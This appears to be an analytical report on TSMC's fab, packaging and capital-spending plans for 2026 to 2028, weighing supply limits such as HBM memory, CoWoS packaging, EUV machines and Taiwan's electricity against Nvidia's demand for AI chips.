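On the October call, Wei announced that TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and another five or six plants abroad. He called the pace unprecedented and gave dates for the main additions.

| Node | Site | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| N2 family | Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | Since late 2025; annual capacity to more than double in 2027 |
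| N3 | Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
| N3 | Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| N3 | Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 |
| N3 | Japan, second fab | 2028 |
| A14 | Not stated on the call | 2028 |

The N2 family includes the original N2, the improved N2P, and A16. Five N2 fabs were due to start raising output in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). N2's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 8 percent in the third. TSMC's total revenue also grew by 16 percent, so its N2 revenue roughly tripled in three months. Capacity in 2027 will more than double from 2026, when many of these fabs were only starting up, so the increase is less dramatic than doubling the capacity of a mature node would be.

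Reports of the October call differ on how many projects TSMC has under way. 张's article gives nearly 25 in its summary but nearly 20 in its transcript. Among Taiwanese outlets, 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* gives nearly 25, while 吳 (2026), in *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, gives nearly 20. An English summary, AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, also gives "near 20 fabs". Nearly 20 is almost certainly right, because 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad make 18 or 19. TSMC's transcript of the July call confirms the 13 plants in Taiwan.

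The larger number was already circulating in September, after Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, spoke at the Semicon Taiwan trade show. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026), citing the Taipei Times, attributes the figure of 25 to him and adds that TSMC used to build five or six plants a year. But Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026) reports that he said nearly 20. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) gives "5-6" as the number of plants overseas, not the number TSMC used to build each year. The figure of 25 may come from adding the overseas plants to a total that already included them.

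The claim in IntelliNews that TSMC is building five times faster than usual looks wrong for the same reason. It compares all the plants in progress with the number TSMC added in a single year, although each plant takes several years to build. In a fairer comparison, TVBS News reports that the pace in 2025 and 2026 was twice that of the previous seven years, when TSMC opened about four fabs a year.

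Five of the plants on which TSMC had broken ground are for advanced packaging rather than making wafers, according to TVBS News. In July, the head of Taiwan's science council said that TSMC would build three more packaging plants at Chiayi, in the south-west of the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026). The plant in Dresden will make chips for cars and industry at 28 to 12 nanometres, according to TSMC's *Company Profile* and TVBS News. It will therefore not add capacity for Nvidia's accelerators.

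### Arizona, Texas and the 40 percent

Arizona is by far TSMC's largest foreign project. By March 2025, TSMC had committed $165 billion to projects in the state, including six wafer fabs. On 16 July 2026 it added $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion. The first fab has been in volume production since the end of 2024, TSMC is moving machines into the second, and construction of the third has begun. When TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022, it expected the first two together to make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 300,000 each.

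Chan (2026), in *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, reports that the new money will probably pay for four more fabs for N2 and newer nodes. On the July call, Wei said "four or more", but he confirmed to an analyst that this included packaging plants, so fewer than four may be wafer fabs. Wei gave no completion date. He said TSMC had a plan and was trying to move quickly, but the schedule would depend on the market and its customers. TSMC can therefore spend the pledged $265 billion more slowly if demand weakens.

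TSMC is building in the United States partly for political reasons. Earlier in 2026, the United States agreed to lower its tariffs on Taiwanese goods, and Taiwan promised about $250 billion of new investment in American technology, including TSMC's. Customers also want American production. Wei said in January that all his AI customers were in the United States and were asking for more support there.

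In October, Wei said for the first time that TSMC was looking at sites outside Arizona and had sent a team to evaluate Texas, but he did not announce a fab there. TSMC was also discussing whether it could use the capacity of Terafab, a planned chip plant backed by Elon Musk.

TSMC earns less on wafers from its foreign fabs because they cost more to run. In October it estimated that new overseas fabs would lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026. That is roughly $3.5 billion on revenue of about $176 billion. TSMC expects the effect to grow to 3 or 4 points over the next few years as more American fabs start up. Wei said in January that the defect rate in Arizona was almost as low as in Taiwan, so the quality of the work does not seem to be the problem. TSMC's overall gross margin was 66 percent in the third quarter,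 so it can easily absorb the extra cost at present, though this would be harder in a downturn.

Accounts differ on how much of the chip industry the United States wants to bring over. Huang arrived in Taiwan two days before the supplier dinner, amid reports that the American government planned to shift 40 percent of the island's chip capacity to the United States. *Jensen Huang clarifies 40% Taiwan chip capacity is new* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports him saying that the 40 percent meant new capacity, not capacity moved out of Taiwan. Huang was interpreting the American government's policy and had good reason to reassure his hosts. But TSMC's plans fit his version better, since the company is adding leading-edge capacity in both places and has announced no transfer of it from Taiwan.

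Even on Huang's interpretation, 40 percent is a high target. Five or six of the 18 or 19 plants in TSMC's October programme (about 30 percent) are abroad, and some of those are in Japan and Germany. TSMC has said Arizona will hold about 30 percent of its capacity at N2 and newer nodes once the site is complete. The July commitment may raise that share, but TSMC's announced plans do not yet reach 40 percent.

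If the United States wanted 40 percent of TSMC's existing capacity, it would need 6.8 million of the company's 17 million wafers a year, the output of about 23 fabs the size of the first two in Arizona. TSMC plans about ten plants there, and not all of them are wafer fabs.

### What TSMC is spending

TSMC's capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on buildings and equipment, changed little between 2021 and 2024 and then rose steeply.

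| Year | Capex (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 |
| 2022 | 36 |
| 2023 | 30 |
| 2024 | 30 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2026 (budget) | 60–64 |
| 2027 (outside forecasts) | 75–90 |

In April 2026, TSMC expected to spend near the top of its January range of $52–56 billion. It raised the range to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October. Between 70 and 80 percent of the money is for advanced nodes and about 10 percent for specialised older technologies. The rest is for packaging, testing, masks and other items.

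TSMC may find it hard to complete its planned spending by December. It spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. That total of $40.6 billion is almost as much as it spent in all of 2025, but TSMC would have to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its planned range. It may have large payments due at the end of the year, but it acknowledged in October that equipment was in short supply, so late deliveries could push some of the spending into 2027.

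TSMC has given no spending figure for 2027. Outside forecasts, which 张 cites from Bloomberg, average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs expecting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Wendell Huang has said only that spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three years. If the average forecast is right, TSMC will spend more than that in 2026 and 2027 alone.

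More spending does not bring a matching increase in wafers. Newer nodes need more machines, and more expensive ones, to make the same number of wafers. In October, TSMC also reported higher prices for equipment, materials and labour. Some capital spending goes to packaging plants, research equipment and replacements for old machines, none of which adds to the wafer count.

### Whether TSMC is on course to double

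TSMC seems to be well on the way to doubling its leading-edge output. In the third quarter of 2026, N5, N3 and N2 brought in 28, 33 and 8 percent of its wafer revenue. Epoch AI's method, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of 1.4 million leading-edge wafers for the quarter, or 5.6 million a year, using its 2025 prices and an assumed $30,000 per N2 wafer. Price increases will have inflated that estimate. If prices were 15 percent higher, the true rate would be about 4.9 million a year, still more than 40 percent above the 3.4 million of 2025.

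To double the 2025 figure, TSMC would have to make 6.8 million. The four new N3 fabs would add about 1.2 million if each were the size of an early Arizona fab, and expanding N2 would add more. Even after losing some N5 capacity to conversion, TSMC could pass 6.8 million in 2028, when most of these fabs should be running. If Huang meant leading-edge capacity, his forecast could come true about eight years early.

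If two-thirds of the 18 or 19 announced plants are wafer fabs, and each makes 300,000 wafers a year, together they would add about 3.6 million wafers to TSMC's present total annual capacity of 17 million, an increase of 21 percent. To double capacity in ten years at a steady 7.2 percent a year, TSMC would have to add about 7 million in the first five. Higher productivity and fabs that have opened but are not yet full would close part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

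TSMC can announce more fabs, and it has ten years. Doubling its total capacity would take about 57 fabs of this size, or nearly six a year. At the pace TVBS News describes for 2025 and 2026, TSMC is building about eight plants a year. If a third of those were for packaging, five or six would be wafer fabs. TSMC would come close to doubling its capacity if it kept up that pace for the decade.

TSMC's $100 billion for four or more plants in Arizona works out at up to $25 billion each, and the company builds more cheaply in Taiwan. At an average of $20 billion, 57 fabs would cost about $1.1 trillion, or $114 billion a year, nearly twice TSMC's 2026 budget. Fabs for older nodes would cost much less, but TSMC is mostly building for the newest ones.

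TSMC might be able to afford nearly that much by the end of the decade. Its 2026 capex budget is about 35 percent of its expected revenue for the year. If revenue reaches $275 billion in 2029, as TSMC's January forecast implies, the same share would be about $96 billion. To add the "much more than 100%" that Huang predicted, TSMC would need its revenue to grow even faster or would have to spend a larger share of it on new fabs.

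## What else must grow: packaging, memory, machines and power

More wafers will give Nvidia more systems only if packaging and memory supply grow too, and in late 2026 wafers, packaging and memory were all scarce. Shortages of packaging, memory or chip-making machines are more likely to delay a doubling of TSMC's leading-edge output than to prevent it. Taiwan's electricity supply is a harder limit and could push more of the growth abroad. A long interruption to Taiwan's fuel imports could also stop existing fabs there.

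### What a million accelerators need

Nvidia's B300, a version of Blackwell with extra memory, has eight stacks of HBM. At 20 accelerators per processor wafer, a million B300s need 50,000 processor wafers, 8 million HBM stacks and perhaps 60,000 to 70,000 CoWoS wafers, which are used for packaging and yield no additional processors.

The CoWoS figure is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. TSMC had capacity for about 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers that year. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took between 80 and just over 90 percent of that capacity and used about 400,000 processor wafers, so they needed 1.2 to 1.4 CoWoS wafers for each processor wafer. At a ratio of 1.3, one CoWoS wafer holds about 15 Blackwell accelerators.

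The number of accelerators that Nvidia can get depends on whichever input runs out first:

accelerators = the smallest of 20L, 15P and M/8

If the supply of CoWoS wafers or HBM stacks limits production, doubling the number of processor wafers gives Nvidia unused dies but no extra accelerators.

The amount of memory per accelerator also changes with each generation. The B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, while Nvidia's earlier H200 carries 141 GB. Memory makers would have had to double their output just to supply as many B300s as H200s.

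### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is roughly the order of the work. TSMC tests the finished processor wafer, cuts it up and discards the dies that fail. It makes interposers on another wafer. These are thin layers that contain wiring but no processors. Machines place the good dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer and join them to it through thousands of tiny metal bumps. TSMC then fills the gaps with resin, grinds the wafer thin and cuts it into modules. It mounts each module on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the module to the rest of the server.

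The processor and memory sit on an interposer because its wires are far finer than a circuit board's, so many more fit between them. The wires are also very short. As a result, data moves faster and with less energy. But an interposer must be large enough to hold the memory as well as the processors, so fewer interposers than processors fit on a wafer, and AI companies need more CoWoS wafers than processor wafers.

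Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. A mistake at this stage wastes memory as well as processors, but TSMC seems to make few. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports a packaging yield above 98 percent. Better yields would therefore add almost nothing to output, so TSMC has to add production lines to package more accelerators.

### How fast packaging is growing

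TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so for past years Epoch AI uses industry reports collected by the forum SemiWiki and the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. In those reports, capacity rose nearly fivefold, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

Estimates for later years differ widely. Epoch AI estimates 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. In July, 吳 reported that the broker Mizuho had raised its forecast for 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports what she calls market chatter. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. It is an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, so its figures need confirmation from another source.

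| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Industry reports, used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Industry reports, used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Industry reports, used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Industry reports, used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | News report, summarised by AsiaAI.FYI |
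| 2026 | 140,000 | Broker's forecast (Mizuho) |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Supply-chain report |
| By 2028 | 260,000 | News report, summarised by AsiaAI.FYI |

The estimates for 2026 probably differ mostly because they were made at different times. Epoch AI published its data in May, while the higher figures appeared between July and September, after forecasters had seen more of TSMC's expansion. About 130,000 seems the most likely figure for the end of 2026.

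It also fits the later estimates. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent by 2027. The article does not give a starting point. Adding 60 percent to 130,000 gives 208,000, very close to Chen's figure, but adding it to Epoch AI's 100,000 gives only 160,000. Growth of another 25 percent from 208,000 would bring TSMC to 260,000 in 2028. The estimates may share sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Equipment makers also have reason to talk up the orders they hope to win.

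If these figures are right, packaging will roughly keep pace with wafers. At 200,000 a month, TSMC could process 2.4 million CoWoS wafers a year, enough for about 1.8 million processor wafers at the 2025 ratio. SemiAnalysis's projection implies that AI will use about as many N3 wafers in 2027. The match is partly coincidental, because some of those N3 wafers are for chips that do not need CoWoS, and Rubin's packages may take up more room than Blackwell's. Still, it suggests that TSMC is planning the two expansions together.

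Packaging can grow this fast because it is cheaper and quicker to expand than wafer production. Packaging, testing, masks and some other items make up only about $6 billion to $13 billion of TSMC's 2026 capital budget. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's July article. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reported the same month that builders were working around the clock at nearly all of TSMC's new plants. The machine makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up the orders, and some feared the wait would delay deliveries.

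### Packaging outside TSMC

Other companies can do some of the packaging. In July, an analyst asked C.C. Wei about EMIB-T, a rival method from Intel that connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Wei said he welcomed it, and that TSMC's own packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and it can sell more of them if someone else packages the chips.

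By November, TSMC was giving AI accelerators priority on its CoWoS lines. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that orders for server CPUs were moving to similar packaging at two Taiwanese companies, ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, and at the American company Amkor. This helps Nvidia by leaving more room for accelerators at TSMC and supplying CPUs for the servers around them.

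TSMC may also raise its packaging prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from October, repeats a supply-chain report that TSMC has not confirmed. A 20 percent increase would hardly reduce demand. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent about $8 billion on packaging in 2025, out of $52 billion on all their accelerator components, so paying 20 percent more for packaging would have raised that total by about 3 percent.

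Packaging materials are also scarce. TrendForce lists substrates and T-glass, a glass cloth that keeps substrates from warping as they heat up. Nvidia noticed the shortages early and reserved large quantities of both, along with wafers, CoWoS and HBM. Google was slower, and a lack of components held back its output. A new packaging line at TSMC therefore helps Nvidia more than its rivals, at least until glass and substrate makers expand too.

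### Memory

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Manufacturers grind the memory dies very thin, stack them and run vertical connections through the silicon, so an accelerator can read from many places at once. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron supply HBM in large quantities.

Micron put the world HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. Because prices differ between generations of HBM, these dollar figures do not show exactly how much more memory the companies made.

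Nvidia and the other AI designers still bought nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows Nvidia's share of HBM rising from about 45 percent in early 2024 to more than 75 percent in late 2025. By then, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI accelerator. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

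Memory makers can make more HBM fairly quickly by converting ordinary DRAM lines. But HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so conversion leaves much less memory for phones and computers. To make much more of both, the companies have to build new fabs, which takes about as long as it does for TSMC. Some customers were worried enough to offer SK Hynix money for new production lines and the EUV machines to go in them, according to Epoch AI.

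High margins give memory makers a strong reason to expand. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, when TSMC's was 68 percent. But memory prices have often collapsed after a burst of building, so memory makers also have reason to be careful. HBM is therefore a serious limit for the next few years, but not clearly one for 2036. TSMC can do little about it. Even if TSMC expanded its fabs perfectly, Nvidia would still have to wait if SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron built too little.

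### Which input is scarcest

Epoch AI finds that the four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of leading-edge wafers. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chips that year. An AI company could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but other industries had no comparable supply of CoWoS or HBM to bid for.

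For packaging, the percentage is strong evidence of a shortage, because Epoch AI compares what the designers used with what TSMC could have processed. A high share means the lines were nearly full. For memory, Epoch AI compares the designers' purchases with total sales, so a share close to 100 percent means only that few others were buying, which could happen even with the factories half empty. Part of the jump in early 2025 came from the loss of other buyers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American export controls closed that market. The better evidence of a memory shortage is that the suppliers had sold out and customers were offering to pay for new factories.

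Epoch AI describes packaging as the tightest constraint from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity, the four designers' share of that capacity fell to 80–85 percent, and memory became the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expected wafers to become a more serious constraint as Rubin and other new accelerators moved to N3.

TrendForce reported in April 2026 that the world's largest technology companies were competing fiercely for N3 wafers. Most high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved from N3 to N2, and Samsung and Intel were too far behind to offer much of an alternative. Customers also could not easily switch foundries, since most companies finish a design one to three years before production and have to fit it to a particular foundry's process.

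Later reports describe several shortages at once. In July, 洪 described TSMC's shortages of N4 wafers, N3 wafers and CoWoS capacity as the key limits on Nvidia's chip supply. (N4 is the version of N5 that Blackwell uses.) In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that N3, N2 and packaging were all in short supply, and that Nvidia and Apple held the largest allocations. CoWoS capacity was still full in November.

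Wafers had clearly become one of the limits by late 2026, but the evidence does not show that they were the tightest. Wei's remark suggests that packaging was tighter, and he can see both wafer production and packaging at TSMC. But he was answering a question about a competitor, and a shortage was a convenient explanation for why TSMC did not mind losing work to Intel. A large stock of unpackaged dies at Nvidia would show that packaging was the tighter limit. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of part-finished inventory in January 2026, but it does not separate bare dies from modules already in packaging.

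There may be no single bottleneck. Suppliers rush to expand whatever is scarcest and are wary of building far ahead of the rest, so the shortages tend to even out. They also differ between customers. One company may have plenty of memory reserved but be waiting for wafers, while its rival has wafers but lacks memory. So Huang's request for "a lot of wafers" was reasonable in January, but TSMC could not have satisfied it with wafers alone.

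### EUV machines

TSMC prints the finest patterns on its leading-edge wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 of the standard "low-NA" EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. It also makes about 130 immersion machines a year, which print somewhat coarser layers with ordinary ultraviolet light, and planned to increase that number at the same rate.

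Three months later, ASML warned that its planned supply would not fully meet customers' demand in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026). Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) adds that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the 30 percent it had discussed for 2028. Some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. These inquiries are not orders, and customers may be asking for more than they need because they expect to receive less.

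TSMC does not say how many EUV machines it needs for a given number of wafers, but a simple formula gives an estimate:

machines = wafers per year × EUV layers per wafer ÷ layers one machine prints per year

An N3 wafer has roughly 20 EUV layers, and N2 probably needs about as many or a few more. The newest machines can print more than 200 wafers an hour under ideal conditions, but they are much slower in a working fab because difficult layers need longer exposure and machines often wait for wafers. If a machine averages 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, it prints about 590,000 layers a year, enough for nearly 30,000 N3 wafers. At that rate, TSMC would need about 3.4 machines for every 100,000 wafers of annual capacity, or about ten for a fab that makes 300,000 a year.

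To double its 2025 leading-edge output, TSMC has to add 3.4 million wafers a year, which would take about 115 machines on these assumptions. If each machine were twice as fast, TSMC would need fewer than 60. If each wafer needed 25 layers and each machine processed 60 wafers an hour, it would need about 180. At more than $200 million each, 115 machines would cost at least $23 billion, more than a third of TSMC's 2026 capital budget.

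ASML could supply the 115 machines, which are less than half of the roughly 260 its plans imply for 2026 to 2028. TSMC also has some of them already, since its leading-edge output in the third quarter of 2026 was running well above the 2025 level. Starting from the 4.9 to 5.6 million wafers a year estimated earlier, TSMC would need only another 40 to 65 machines to reach 6.8 million, and ASML expects to make about 195 over 2027 and 2028.

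Memory makers now need those machines too, so competition for them is growing. When an analyst on ASML's July call asked about 75 percent growth in its memory business, the company replied that its customers were expanding both HBM and ordinary DRAM, and that each new generation of DRAM used more EUV layers, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Nvidia needs both TSMC and the memory makers to succeed, because a machine that goes to TSMC instead of SK Hynix makes more processors but leaves less memory to put beside them.

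In July, TSMC's Wendell Huang said that the company worked with toolmakers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. By October, TSMC had acknowledged a shortage of equipment. He may still prove mostly right, because ASML's warning was about all its customers together, and TSMC is one of the largest and plans early. A smaller chipmaker would probably have to wait longer for tools.

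ASML has ways to raise output fairly soon. It said in July that it could expand in its existing buildings, without a new cleanroom. It also sells upgrades that let installed machines print more wafers. Its revenue from servicing and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, which suggests that chipmakers are buying these upgrades. The fab's other equipment still has to keep up with the faster machines.

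Doubling TSMC's total capacity would be much harder. If all 17 million extra wafers were at N3 or newer, TSMC would need about 575 EUV machines, or more than five years of ASML's production at the 2028 rate. Unless ASML kept expanding, TSMC would have to take more than half of ASML's output to get them within ten years. Many of the extra wafers could be at older nodes, which need few EUV machines or none. Even if none were, EUV supply would slow the doubling but not make it impossible.

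### Taiwan's electricity

TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 9 percent of Taiwan's total. Much of it runs the equipment that keeps the cleanrooms cool and free of dust. The printing machines also use a lot of power, and a single EUV machine draws more than a megawatt.

If TSMC doubled its total capacity in Taiwan and used the same amount of electricity per wafer, it would need another 25 terawatt-hours a year. That is a constant supply of almost 3 gigawatts, about what three large nuclear reactors produce. TSMC's share of the island's electricity would rise to about 16 percent if nobody else used more. The real figure could be higher, because wafers at newer nodes go through many more steps and use much more energy.

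Doubling only leading-edge output would take less power, about 1.4 gigawatts if N5 and N3 account for half of TSMC's electricity use, which is probably close to right. TSMC also plans to build some of the new fabs abroad, which reduces the amount of power Taiwan has to supply.

Taiwan has been closing power stations as well as opening them. It shut its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025 and now relies mainly on natural gas and coal. New gas plants, offshore wind farms and the power lines that connect them can take longer to plan and build than a fab. A power shortage would probably first appear as a delay in approving or connecting a new fab, because the government would be very reluctant to cut off power to TSMC, the country's most important company.

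If the delays continued, TSMC would build more of its fabs outside Taiwan, at a higher cost. This hardly matters for Jensen Huang's forecast, since he did not say where the capacity would be. Electricity can therefore limit how much TSMC makes in Taiwan without setting a firm limit on its total output.

### Water, land, engineers and fuel

Fabs need very pure water to rinse wafers between steps. In 2021, during Taiwan's worst drought in more than half a century, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to save water for homes and industry. TSMC brought in some of its supply by lorry and kept its fabs running. It has since expanded its use of recycled water, and Taiwan can build desalination plants if it has to. These measures add cost, but water is a small part of the price of a leading-edge wafer, and a shortage would hurt farmers most.

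Land is scarce near TSMC's main research centre in Hsinchu, and residents sometimes object to losing their homes or fields. In 2023, TSMC dropped a plan to expand at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after local protests. It then found sites further south. Opposition to a site can delay TSMC by a few years, but it has not yet stopped the company from expanding.

The supply of engineers will shrink slowly. Most new graduates TSMC hires in the mid-2030s will have been born in the early 2010s, when Taiwan had roughly 200,000 births a year, down from about 300,000 in 2000. TSMC can probably still staff its fabs, because it can offer higher pay than most employers in Taiwan, recruit from abroad and automate more of the work. Its local suppliers, which need many of the same people, may find hiring harder.

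Fuel supply is also a risk, because Taiwan imports about 95 percent of its energy and stores only about 11 days' worth of natural gas. Coal stocks last longer, and the government could ration electricity to keep the fabs running for a while. But a war or blockade that stopped gas tankers for more than a few weeks would force deep power cuts across the economy. A sudden loss of power can ruin wafers that are months into production.

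TSMC's foreign fabs would keep running in that case, but many of their chips still depend on Taiwan. AsiaAI.FYI notes that at least some wafers from Arizona have to go there for packaging. Until TSMC and its partners can do that work in the United States on a large scale, a blockade of Taiwan would also delay accelerators with processors made in Phoenix.

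## The risk of building too much or too little

If TSMC builds too little, Nvidia and the companies that use its chips lose far more profit than TSMC does, but TSMC pays for the idle fabs if it builds too much. Huang therefore has good reason to ask for more capacity than Wei would choose to build. Huang's forecasts for 2026 have mostly held up, and by October Nvidia had backed them with $390 billion of commitments to suppliers. But nearly all the commitments whose dates are public end by January 2029, when some of TSMC's new fabs will barely have opened.

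### What an idle fab costs

Most of a fab's costs stay the same whether it is busy or idle. The largest is depreciation, the price of the buildings and machines spread over several years in the accounts. TSMC generally depreciates machines over five years and buildings over up to twenty.

A hypothetical N3 fab costs $20 billion, three-quarters of it for machines. It can make 300,000 wafers a year, the same as each of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs, and sells them for $20,000 each, Epoch AI's estimate of the price. Staff and maintenance cost $750 million a year regardless of output, and materials and power cost $2,000 per wafer. Those two running costs are guesses, but depreciation affects the result much more.

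| Each year, in the first five years | Full | 60 percent full |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers sold | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Revenue | $6.0 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Depreciation | $3.25 billion | $3.25 billion |
| Staff and maintenance | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Materials and power | $0.6 billion | $0.36 billion |
| Profit or loss | $1.4 billion profit | $0.76 billion loss |
| Cost per wafer | $15,300 | $24,200 |

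The fab breaks even at 74 percent of capacity. In a glut, customers would also push for lower prices, and a 20 percent price cut would nearly double the fab's loss at 60 percent of capacity.

TSMC would still keep a $20 billion fab running at 60 percent of capacity, because each wafer brings in much more than its materials and power cost. The fab would earn back its cost in about eight years, compared with a little over four at full capacity. Once TSMC has written off the machines, the fab makes a profit even at 60 percent. A glut therefore does the most damage if it comes soon after a burst of building.

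In January, an analyst asked Wei whether demand for AI was real. Wei replied that he was "also very nervous about it", because spending TSMC's record budget carelessly would be "a big disaster".

Building too much would probably not be fatal to TSMC. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $46.7 billion and an operating margin of 58.7 percent. If it had sold 40 percent less and saved nothing on costs, its operating profit would have fallen from about $27 billion to $9 billion. It also had about $126 billion in cash and securities, according to 张. But its fixed costs are rising quickly. Depreciating all of its 2026 capital spending over five years would add about $12 billion a year to those costs.

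### Why Nvidia wants more fabs than TSMC does

Nvidia makes much more money from a wafer than TSMC does. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion and spent $24.1 billion on making what it sold, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. That is about four dollars of sales for each dollar of cost. Because wafers are only part of that cost, a $20,000 wafer supports more than $80,000 of sales and $60,000 of gross profit for Nvidia.

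TSMC makes $18,000 on the same wafer after paying for materials and power. At that rate, it has to sell 222,000 wafers a year to cover the fixed costs of the example fab. A single company that combined TSMC and Nvidia would make at least $78,000 per wafer and could cover those costs with about 51,000 wafers, or 17 percent of capacity. TSMC would lose a lot of money on a fab that ran at a quarter of capacity, but the two companies combined would still come out ahead.

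This calculation assumes that Nvidia could sell every extra chip at its present profit margin, which would become harder as supply grew. But the gap is large enough to explain why Huang presses suppliers to expand. Taipei Times reported that in June 2026 he told reporters the second half of 2027 would be much bigger than 2026, "so everybody must be prepared". Nvidia pays nothing if TSMC builds a fab that later stands half empty, unless Nvidia has promised to buy the wafers.

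### Ben Thompson's case against TSMC's caution

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery article, that TSMC had been too cautious. Its capex was almost flat between 2021 and 2024. The hyperscalers began spending much more on data centres soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but TSMC's capex fell in 2023. Fabs take two to three years to build, so this led to a shortage in 2025 and 2026. Executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all said they could not meet demand for AI computing, and Wei said customers had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck".

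Thompson accepts that this caution was rational for TSMC, since a foundry's costs do not fall when its orders do. But he argues that when TSMC declines the risk, it passes to the hyperscalers, which lose sales they could have made with more chips. These losses are harder to see than an empty fab, but Thompson thinks they could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not expect pleading with TSMC to help, because it has already refused to take this risk. He thinks TSMC will invest more only if it fears losing customers to Samsung or Intel, and that a successful rival would also add fabs of its own.

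His explanation fits 2026 better than 2025. In 2025, packaging and memory held AI companies back more than wafers did, so more wafer fabs would have done little for them. Packaging also takes up only a small part of TSMC's capex. In 2026 wafers were short, and fabs begun in 2023 and 2024 would have been opening by then.

Weak demand outside AI also gave TSMC a reason to hold back in 2023. Phone and computer makers were working through unsold stock, TSMC's revenue fell, and some of its existing capacity stood idle.

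Thompson also makes a misleading comparison between the growth of TSMC's capex and that of the hyperscalers. A hyperscaler has to buy more accelerators every year to keep expanding, but TSMC can make wafers in the same fab for decades. TSMC can therefore supply rapid growth in data centres without increasing its capex as fast as the hyperscalers do.

### How TSMC checks that demand is real

Wei spent three or four months before the January call talking to customers and to his "customers' customers", mainly the hyperscalers. He was particularly worried that they would run out of electricity, but they told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. TSMC also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling equipment, and found no serious problem. In October, Wei said that the teams TSMC had sent to American data-centre sites had good news, and that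 the cloud companies were well prepared.

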